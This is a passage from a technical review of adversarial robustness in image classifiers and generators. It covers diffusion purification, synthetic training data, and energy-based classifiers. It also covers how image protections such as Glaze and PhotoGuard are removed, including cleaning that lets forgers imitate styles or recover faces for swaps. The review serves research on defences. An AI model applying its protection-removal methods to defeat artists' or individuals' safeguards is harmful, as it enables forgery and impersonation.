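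When Liu and Wei used the same noise in the attack and the test, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% under plain PGD and 59.3% with averaging. They attribute the 48-point drop from plain PGD to gradient masking by randomness. This probably overstates the effect, because their averaged attack was weaker than those in *ADBM* and other papers, which had already reduced accuracy to about 46%. With 46% as the baseline, randomness accounts for roughly 22 points.

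On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, holding the noise fixed reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. The attack was BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. Wang and colleagues, who studied attacks that carry over between defended models, found that this assumption suits JPEG compression and blurring but not diffusion purifiers, which substantially alter even clean images. An attack using the exact gradient might therefore reduce accuracy below 29.5%.

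An attacker normally can't know the noise in advance, so 23.7% underestimates how often DiffPure would classify a single attacked image correctly in use. The figure does estimate how much the cleaning itself protects the classifier, apart from any protection due to the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

### What the cleaning does

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the originals instead of restoring them. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average Euclidean distance from the original from 1.08 to 3.64. The purified images also scored lower on a standard measure of visual similarity to the originals. Wang and colleagues likewise found that purifiers rarely reverse an attack's changes and mostly smooth them out.

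The remaining protection comes from the purifier compressing the space around each image. Liu and Wei held the noise constant and purified many slightly altered versions of one picture. The versions' average distance from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. The purifier moved the whole group to a different place but also squeezed it together, so an attacker's change had less effect on what the classifier received.

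Stronger purification shrinks small random changes more, and the system resists more attacks. At t = 10, the changes kept 55% of their size and the system resisted 0.1% of attacks. At t = 100, they kept 23% and it resisted 23.7%, and at t = 150, they kept 20% and it resisted 35.3%. A version that ran only the denoising steps, without adding noise, resisted 43.0% of attacks at t = 150. The denoising network evidently provides this part of the protection even without the added noise.

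However, compression mostly shrinks changes that make a picture look unnatural and preserves those that resemble ordinary differences between photographs. An attacker can exploit this by making smooth changes over large areas instead of fine-grained ones. Kassis and colleagues designed such an attack, and *TARO* (2026) reports that it reduced accuracy with a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so the table above leaves this result out, though a forger has no reason to respect a per-pixel limit either.

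*TARO* proposes a different purifier, which uses optimisation guided by a diffusion model to search for a cleaner image. In its developers' tests, it resisted the same attack much better, including on images altered to attack DiffPure. Defences with optimisation loops are among the hardest to attack properly, so this result needs outside confirmation.

### Purifiers without randomness, and purifiers for agents

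*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested purifiers that involve no randomness. These are image compression models, which reduce a picture to a short code and rebuild it. Some rebuild the picture as accurately as possible, which tends to blur it. Others generate plausible detail, such as leaf texture on a tree, so that the result looks real.

A ResNet-50 classifier resisted attack better when the compression model in front of it, MRIC, produced more realistic images. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255, the classifier kept 26.68% accuracy at MRIC's low-realism setting and 39.00% at its high-realism setting. With a budget of 8/255, it kept 12.20% and 21.10%. With JPEG compression instead of MRIC, accuracy was 5.19% at 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes attacks harder and that gradient masking doesn't explain the result.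 However, their usual attack took only ten steps, and they attacked MRIC only with PGD, so 39.00% is a loose upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the strongest attack within that budget.

A newer use for purifiers is to protect agents, AI systems that read a web page and act on it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues put a diffusion purifier in front of an agent that had to choose one of five products on a shop page. An attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, enough for people to notice. With the purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of 60 attacked pages. With simple filters that lowered accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did, it chose correctly on at most 40.0%.

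The purifier had to work at the page's full resolution. Shrinking images to the diffusion model's usual size lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 points at full resolution.

The 85.0% result is evidence only about attackers who knew the agent's model but didn't know that a purifier was protecting it. Attackers who know about a defense can be much more successful. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which JPEG compression cut the success rate of attacks on a similar agent from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% when the attackers took the compression into account.

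### Extra training images

A generative model can also supply extra images for training and play no part once the classifier is in use. Adversarial training requires the network to classify each training image correctly under every permitted change, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. A large network can learn to resist attacks on those images without resisting attacks on new ones, which is why robust accuracy on test images can fall as training continues. Adding generated images makes this memorisation harder.

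The developer uses a diffusion model to generate pictures of a chosen class, such as cat or truck, so each picture comes with its label. The diffusion model usually learns from the same 50,000 images as the classifier and has no outside information. It can still combine poses, colours and backgrounds in ways that the original images don't, and the classifier needs these new examples.

The quality of the generator matters. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy with 1 million images from a recent diffusion model. The same kind of network had reached 63.38% with 100 million images from a mixture of older generators, including GANs.

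*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, from February 2026, tried to use more of what the diffusion model has learned. During adversarial training, the researchers gave the classifier an attacked image x + δ and gave a frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of the original, xₜ. They then added a term to the loss that rewards agreement between the internal features of the two networks:

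loss = adversarial training loss − 1.2 · s(g(h(x + δ)), h′(xₜ))

Here h and h′ are the features of the classifier and the diffusion model, g is a small trainable network that converts one kind of feature into the other, and s is cosine similarity. The term pulls the features of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for the original. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the robust figures are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

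| Network | Synthetic images | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary, with alignment | Robust accuracy | Robust, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 89.18% | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 92.32% | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 93.17% | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 (transformer) | 20 million | 92.21% | 93.26% | 66.41% | 67.68% |
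| ViT-B/2 (transformer) | 50 million | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |

The synthetic images helped far more than the alignment did. The runs with more images also trained for longer, but the longer training explains little of the gain. Doubling the training time with 1 million images raised robust accuracy only from 63.35% to 63.96%.

Alignment consistently improved both ordinary and robust accuracy, which is unusual because making a classifier more robust normally lowers its ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, synthetic images raised a ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and alignment raised it to 56.42%. Alignment added about 4% to the training time on CIFAR-10 and 13% on ImageNet.

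These figures are more reliable than those for purifiers. The diffusion model is used only during training, so the classifier has no randomness or denoising loop to obstruct AutoAttack.

### Small classifiers on frozen features

Adversarial training takes a great deal of computation. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) tried to avoid it by training small classifiers on features from a frozen diffusion model, which had learned without labels. Each classifier was either a single linear layer or a single attention layer, the basic component of a transformer, and trained for 20 epochs on ordinary images.

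On CIFAR-10, one linear version had 77% accuracy on unaltered images, which fell to 49.19% under 20 steps of PGD and 5% under AutoAttack. The best attention version had 73% accuracy on unaltered images and 56% under AutoAttack. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* acknowledges that this is still below the best adversarially trained networks.

But the same attention version was only 39.43% accurate under 20-step PGD and 44.38% under APGD. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than 44.38%. The AutoAttack figures are all whole percentages, which suggests a small sample of images. The random noise may also have made the attack less effective, because a similar version lost more than half of its robust accuracy once other researchers averaged over the noise.

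The study also applied the method to object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. After adversarial training, one detector scored 57.02 on unaltered images and 57.19 under an attack on its labels. The attack probably failed, since the score rose slightly.

The diffusion features themselves seem to offer some protection. The February 2026 study removed the randomness and found that a linear layer on these features resisted small changes to the input better than an ordinary network did, but could not replace adversarial training against larger changes.

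### Reading a classifier as an energy function

A joint energy-based model (JEM) uses one network as both classifier and generative model. An ordinary classifier returns a score f(x)[y] for each label, and softmax turns the scores into p(y|x). JEM interprets the same scores as a joint distribution:

p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Summing over the labels gives the density of the image, p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with the energy

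E(x) = −log Σ exp(f(x)[y])

This works because softmax ignores the overall level of the scores, so ordinary training doesn't constrain that level and JEM can use it to model the data. For example, an image with scores of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" gets an 88% probability of "cat", and so does an image with scores of 103 and 101. But JEM gives the second image a density e¹⁰⁰ times higher.

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over all possible images, but training doesn't require it. Training raises the density of real images and lowers the density of images drawn from the model. To draw an image, the procedure starts from noise and takes many small steps towards higher density, adding a little random noise at each step.

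This makes the classifier a generator but does little to make it more robust. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the original JEM labelled 92.90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 4.28% under AutoAttack. A later version, JEM++, labelled 41.06% correctly under AutoAttack. A likely reason for the weakness is that the sampling procedure rarely produces images a few brightness steps away from a real photograph, so training does little to correct the density where an attacker searches. The score-based classifier had the same problem.

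Jiang and colleagues measured how much an attack raises the energy of an image. The average rise was 10.18 for an ordinary network, 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 for an adversarially trained network. They concluded that a model that keeps this rise small should be robust. The correlation between a small rise and robustness may be partly automatic, because their plots use the joint energy of an image and its label, which is the negative of the label's score, so an attack that lowers the correct label's score necessarily raises that energy.

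### Adding adversarial training to JEM

Their method, EB-JDAT, adds an adversarial search to JEM's training. For each batch of images, it does the following:

1. Draw images from the model and adjust the density, as in JEM.
2. Search around each training image, in five steps and within 8/255, for an altered version with higher energy.
3. Change the weights to reduce the difference in energy between the altered image and its original.
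4. Train the network to give the altered image the correct label.

Steps 2 and 3 have the same form as adversarial training, with energy in place of the usual loss:

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of E_θ(x + δ | x) − E_θ(x) ]

The paper's introduction gives EB-JDAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 68.76% under AutoAttack, but its results table lists 68.76% under 20-step PGD and 66.12% under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. The highest AutoAttack result in the paper is 66.30%, with 90.39% accuracy on unaltered images.

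EB-JDAT's result beats those of all nine adversarial training methods in the comparison that used no synthetic images, the best of which reached 55.52%. It also beats the 63.35% that the same architecture reached with 1 million synthetic images. EB-JDAT needed about 67 hours on one graphics card, while Jiang and colleagues estimate about 1,438 hours for the run with synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the two methods nearly tied, at 35.63% and 35.65%.

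EB-JDAT performs well for the amount of training it needs, but the comparison leaves out more robust classifiers. The same architecture reaches 67.31% with 20 million synthetic images, and the best network on RobustBench reaches 75.28%. EB-JDAT's figures come from its developers' tests, which used standard AutoAttack without adapting it to the defence. RobustBench doesn't list the method because the leaderboard's newest models date from 2024. Re-testing it should be fairly easy, since the trained network classifies an image in a single pass without randomness.

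### Other hybrids

Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, used ten small networks, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Each learned to distinguish its own class from attacked images of the other classes, and Yin interpreted its output as the log density of that class, up to a constant. The classifier chooses the class with the highest output. When attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, it was 72.27% accurate, compared with 70.17% for an adversarially trained discriminative network of about the same total size. Its advantage grew as this limit was raised, but it was less accurate on unaltered images, at 88.12% against 90.83%.

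The 2-point lead is modest, and Yin used the test images to decide when to stop training, which can inflate the result. Yin also trained the networks to tell classes apart under attack. So although their outputs can be read as densities, their robustness isn't evidence that modelling the images would make a classifier robust without adversarial training.

*A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) used a variational autoencoder as a generative classifier, without adversarial training, and gave it both the image and the features of VGG, an older convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, it kept over 80% accuracy with an attack budget of 0.05 and about 50% with 0.1, while VGG alone fell below 20%. These results are weak evidence of robustness. The paper describes the budget as a Euclidean distance, and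 if so, the system misclassified about half the images at a fifth of the usual budget of 0.5. The classifier also draws random codes for every image, and the paper doesn't mention averaging over these draws in its attacks, which were a single gradient step and 30-step PGD.

### Separating the two contributions

Jiang and colleagues trained versions of the JEM++-based EB-JDAT with parts of the method switched off, which separates the effect of generative modelling from that of adversarial training. Training only on attacked images with their correct labels gave 62.96% robust accuracy, although training collapsed at epoch 41 of 100. Adding the energy of attacked images prevented the collapse and raised robust accuracy to 64.69%. Adding the model of ordinary images, the part that comes from JEM, improved the generated pictures and raised accuracy on ordinary images by half a percentage point,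 but had no measurable benefit for robust accuracy, which was 64.61%.

The 62.96% is already more than 7 points above the best of the nine competing methods, so most of EB-JDAT's lead over them must come from other differences in training, not from energy.

Feature alignment provides clearer evidence that the generative model itself contributes to robustness. The February 2026 study replaced the diffusion model with a discriminative network of the same design that had learned to classify equally noisy images. Robust accuracy with 1 million synthetic images fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% without any alignment. Training on noisy images alone can't explain the benefit, so learning to generate must have produced more useful features. But alignment with the diffusion model added less than a percentage point in this case and about 2.4 points at most on CIFAR-10.

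Of the ways to add a generative model, using it to make synthetic training images helps the most. Adversarial training raises a WideResNet's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0% to about 55%, and 20 million generated images add about 12 points, even though the network in that test was slightly smaller. This gain also depends on adversarial training, because the network learns from attacked versions of the generated images. Purification is the main case in which a generative model provides substantial robustness without adversarial training, but accuracy falls to between 17% and 24% once the attacker knows the noise used.

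## How easily are image generators themselves misled?

An image generator outputs a picture, not a label that a tester could mark wrong. An attack therefore succeeds if a small change to the input makes the generator reconstruct, edit or imitate something other than what the input shows. The tester has to decide how different the output must be for the attack to count.

### Early attacks on autoencoders

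The first such attacks, now mainly of historical interest, targeted autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make a picture of one digit come out as another. They searched for the change δ that minimises

distance(Enc(x + δ), Enc(y)) + C · |δ|

where Enc is the encoder, y is the target picture and C sets the penalty for visible changes. They had first tried to push the output directly towards the target, but that only blurred it.

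They ran the search on 25 pairs of pictures, using 100 values of C for each pair. Until the output reached the target, moving it closer required a roughly proportional increase in distortion. Imperceptible changes like those that fool classifiers barely altered the reconstruction. They concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers.

Part of that difference comes from softmax, the final step that converts a classifier's raw scores into probabilities and has no equivalent in a reconstruction. Tabacof and colleagues found that the raw scores also move in proportion to the distortion, but softmax turns this steady movement into a jump. If the wrong label goes from 2 points behind to 2 points ahead, its probability rises from 12% to 88%.

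*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a hypothetical attack on two people who save bandwidth by sending each other codes instead of pictures. The attacker gives the sender an altered picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the picture's code into a request for money.

On photographs of house numbers, their attack on the code turned about 85 of 100 pictures into convincing zeros, compared with about 5 for an attack on the output. But attacking the output worked slightly better on celebrity faces, so the failure that Tabacof and colleagues saw does not happen in every case. The changes to the faces were large, about 21 or 22 brightness steps per value if the values ran from 0 to 1.

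Kos and colleagues also attached a classifier to the codes and attacked the classifier. It output the attacker's chosen digit every time, but many of the reconstructions didn't show that digit. This fits the idea that generators are harder to mislead, although the attack was optimised against the classifier, not the decoder.

### Altering a picture to protect it

People who attack diffusion models are usually trying to protect a picture. The owner slightly alters a photograph or painting before posting it, to mislead the generator a forger might run on it. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (2020) had already done this against GANs that change a person's age, hair colour or other features, and was the first work to try adversarial training on such generators. The survey *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) cites a finding that image reconstruction could easily remove these early protections.

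Three tools from 2023 brought the idea to diffusion models:

- PhotoGuard, from *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), tries to make edits of a picture look unrealistic. Its developers accepted that nobody can rule out malicious editing completely, and aimed to make it more expensive.
- *Glaze* (2023) protects artists against style mimicry, in which a forger trains a generator further on an artist's work so that it produces new pictures in the same style.
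- *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) protects people against generators trained further on a few photographs of them. In its tests with four training photographs, it still worked when two were unprotected, but less well as the forger obtained more clean ones.

Most of these generators, such as Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses the picture into a code, a denoiser removes noise from noisy versions of that code, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. The owner can target the encoder or the denoiser.

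An attack on the encoder looks for a permitted change δ that minimises

|Enc(x + δ) − Enc(y)|²

where y might be a plain grey image. The denoiser then receives a code much like that of a grey image, and the edit loses the original subject. PhotoGuard's cheaper version does this. Glaze and a similar tool called Mist also target the encoder, according to Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, but they aim for a code that decodes into a different style.

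An attack on the denoiser, such as Anti-DreamBooth, instead raises the error that training had lowered:

E|n − n̂(zₜ, t)|²

Here zₜ is the code with noise n mixed in. This attack also goes through the encoder, because zₜ comes from Enc(x + δ). Its success therefore doesn't establish that the denoiser is weak.

### Is the encoder the weak point?

Some diffusion models have no encoder and remove noise directly from the pixels. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) altered pictures to raise the denoiser's error in models with and without an encoder, then edited the altered pictures. They measured the damage by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is higher when the statistics of two sets of images differ more. The table shows how much the alteration raised the FID of the edited pictures.

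| Model | Denoiser works on | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | codes | +68 | +134 | +181 |
| DiT | codes | +36 | +55 | +89 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | +2 | −3 | +1 |

The choice of pictures doesn't explain the gap, since DiT and Guided Diffusion both edited ImageNet photographs. The result for DeepFloyd's second stage is less convincing because that model also receives a small copy of the picture as a guide, which Xue and Chen left out of the attack.

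They blame the encoder, which can make a tiny change in the pixels up to ten times as large in the code before the model adds any noise. A pixel-based denoiser receives the change at its original size, mixed with noise of the kind it has learned to remove.

Other experiments support this explanation. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) bypassed the encoder and altered the codes directly, but these attacks often failed. *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) spoiled edits by attacking the encoder alone, using 3.39% of the whole model's parameters.

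Repairing the encoder offers another way to test this explanation. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, ran 2,100 editing tasks on pictures protected with a budget of 16/255. One of their clean-up methods only retrains the encoder to ignore noise, and another redraws the whole picture with a different generator. For PhotoGuard, which attacks the encoder, the FID between edits of protected and clean pictures fell from 69.9 to 33.7 with the retrained encoder and to 33.9 with the redrawing. For AdvDM, which raises the denoiser's error, it fell from 60.4 to 39.6 and 24.5, respectively. Retraining the encoder thus worked about as well as redrawing against PhotoGuard, but less well against AdvDM.

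The denoiser isn't immune, however. In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) successfully attacked pixel-based models by changing two parts of the attack. They pushed the features in the middle of the denoiser away from those of the original picture, instead of raising the error of the final noise prediction. They also searched for the altered picture through the codes of a separate autoencoder, which favours smooth, natural-looking changes over pixel noise. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025) likewise argues that attacking the final prediction misses weaknesses in earlier layers.

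Shih and colleagues limit how different the picture looks, not how much each pixel changes, so their result doesn't contradict the table, but it shows that the table overstates how robust pixel-based models are in general. Xue and Chen also tried two stronger attacks designed for latent models. Both failed, but neither targeted the middle features. The evidence supports a narrower claim than "pixel is a barrier", namely that the encoder is the easiest part to attack and that a denoiser without one resists small per-pixel changes aimed at its output.

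### How long the protections last

PhotoGuard appeared in February 2023. By April, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) had shown that ordinary compression could let a forger edit a protected picture and keep its subject. But the outcome depends on the strength of the protection. With a budget of 16/255, Xue and Chen found that compression lowered the FID of edits only from 375 to 359 for PhotoGuard, compared with 166 for unprotected pictures. Cleaning with a pixel-based diffusion model worked much better, reducing the FID for AdvDM from 297 to 161, slightly below the unprotected figure.

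FID doesn't measure whether a picture captures an artist's style, so Hönig and colleagues had people judge the imitations. They used existing tools to clean protected works by ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the cleaned works. Participants compared each resulting imitation with one made from the same artist's unprotected works. They would prefer the imitation from protected works 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

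The best single cleaning method had a median score above 40% against each of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The contemporary artists, whose work the generator had probably rarely seen, were no safer than the historical ones, with scores of 43.5% and 42.2% respectively. Even without cleaning, participants preferred 30% of the imitations from works protected by Glaze. Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%, and Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in how they trained the generator.

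The participants were online workers, not artists, so they might have missed differences that matter to a painter. Protection also varied considerably between artists. But the scores are too far from zero for the tools to have worked as users expected.

Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to counter the cleaning methods in the study. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a removal method on pictures protected by that version and reported promising results. Updates also can't help pictures already online, so a forger can attack them with methods developed after they were posted. Glaze's developers had acknowledged this limitation.

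By 2026, forgers no longer needed a specialised method to remove image protections. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose image models on six protection schemes, including watermarks. The models weakened all six and outperformed specialised attacks where the two were compared. The researchers also tried designing two protections with this attack in mind, and both failed.

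They conclude that latent models remove protections better than pixel-based ones, which seems to contradict Xue and Chen, who found that cleaning with a latent model didn't work. But the two studies tested different combinations of protections and cleaning models. Xue and Chen's protections targeted Stable Diffusion's encoder and carried over to similar models, whereas several of the schemes in the 2026 study had other targets. The 2026 results are also mixed. For one watermark, 87.8% of the marks were still detectable after cleaning with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a latent model, compared with 28.0% for DiffPure, which is pixel-based, and 25.8% for FLUX, a newer latent model. The most important factors are probably how capable the cleaning model is and how much it differs from the model the protection was made for.

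Zhao and colleagues explain why such a difference helps the forger. Unlike a classifier, which leaves an altered picture as it is even when the attack fails to transfer, a generator unaffected by a protection can redraw the picture without it. The forger can then edit the clean copy with any tool, including the one the protection was designed to stop. Small differences between models aren't enough for this. The study's protections were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but disrupted edits by version 2.0 about as much.

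Newer protections are designed to survive cleaning. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, describes one that places its changes in the frequencies that JPEG compression preserves. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (November 2026) includes random cleaning in training so that the protection's changes survive light purification. Heavier cleaning remains a problem, including redrawing by a model unlike the one used in training. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) says part of the difficulty is that a change can survive a pixel-based purifier only by misleading a model that has no vulnerable encoder.

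*MIRAGE* (2026) points out that most of the powerful commercial editors are available only through an online interface, so the owner can't compute a gradient through them.

### What this means for spoofing

Unlike robustness in a face matcher, which helps the defender, robustness in a generator that copies faces helps the forger, because small changes to a photograph won't stop the generator from copying the subject's face.

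Pleimling and colleagues tested whether cleaning a picture defeats UnGANable, a protection meant to stop GANs from reproducing a face well enough to manipulate it. They used only pictures that UnGANable had protected successfully, so at first none of the reproduced faces matched the right person. After Stable Diffusion 3 cleaned the pictures, 77.8% matched, compared with 63% after simple smoothing. The test faces were computer-generated, so the rates for real photographs may differ.

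A face swap needs only one usable photograph. If cleaning worked at that rate independently on each picture, a forger with three protected photographs of the same person would have a 99% chance of recovering at least one. Real failures are probably related, because some faces may be harder to recover than others, but each extra protected picture still gives the forger another chance. The obvious next test would be to try cleaning off the pixel changes that Wang and colleagues proposed against face swapping with a current image model.

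A provider could instead build the protection into its own encoder, as one system in the 2026 survey does. The forger would then lose the advantage of moving second when using that provider's service, but would keep it when using a downloaded generator.

### Why these results have no robust accuracy

Damage to a picture is a matter of degree, so it can't be counted the way robust accuracy counts correct labels. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely edits of protected pictures matched edits of the clean originals, pixel by pixel. Cleaning the protected pictures raised this similarity by about 3 to 6 decibels, and every 3 decibels halves the average squared difference. The scale has no threshold that separates a failed forgery from a successful one. Even compressing an unprotected picture before editing typically changed the result by 20 brightness steps per value, though the edit may have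 been just as useful to a forger.

A stronger attack can only lower a classifier's measured robust accuracy, but a generator's measured robustness to protections can go either way. It falls when the owner alters the image more strongly and rises when the forger cleans it up better, so the result also depends on whether the researchers let the owner or the forger act last.

The same kind of model can look robust when it edits images and fragile when it classifies them. Input changes of size 8/255 barely affected edits by pixel-based diffusion models, but they reduced a pixel-based diffusion classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than half. The classifier depends on small differences in error, which an attacker can reverse while barely changing the predicted noise. An editor that uses this prediction will therefore still produce a normal picture.
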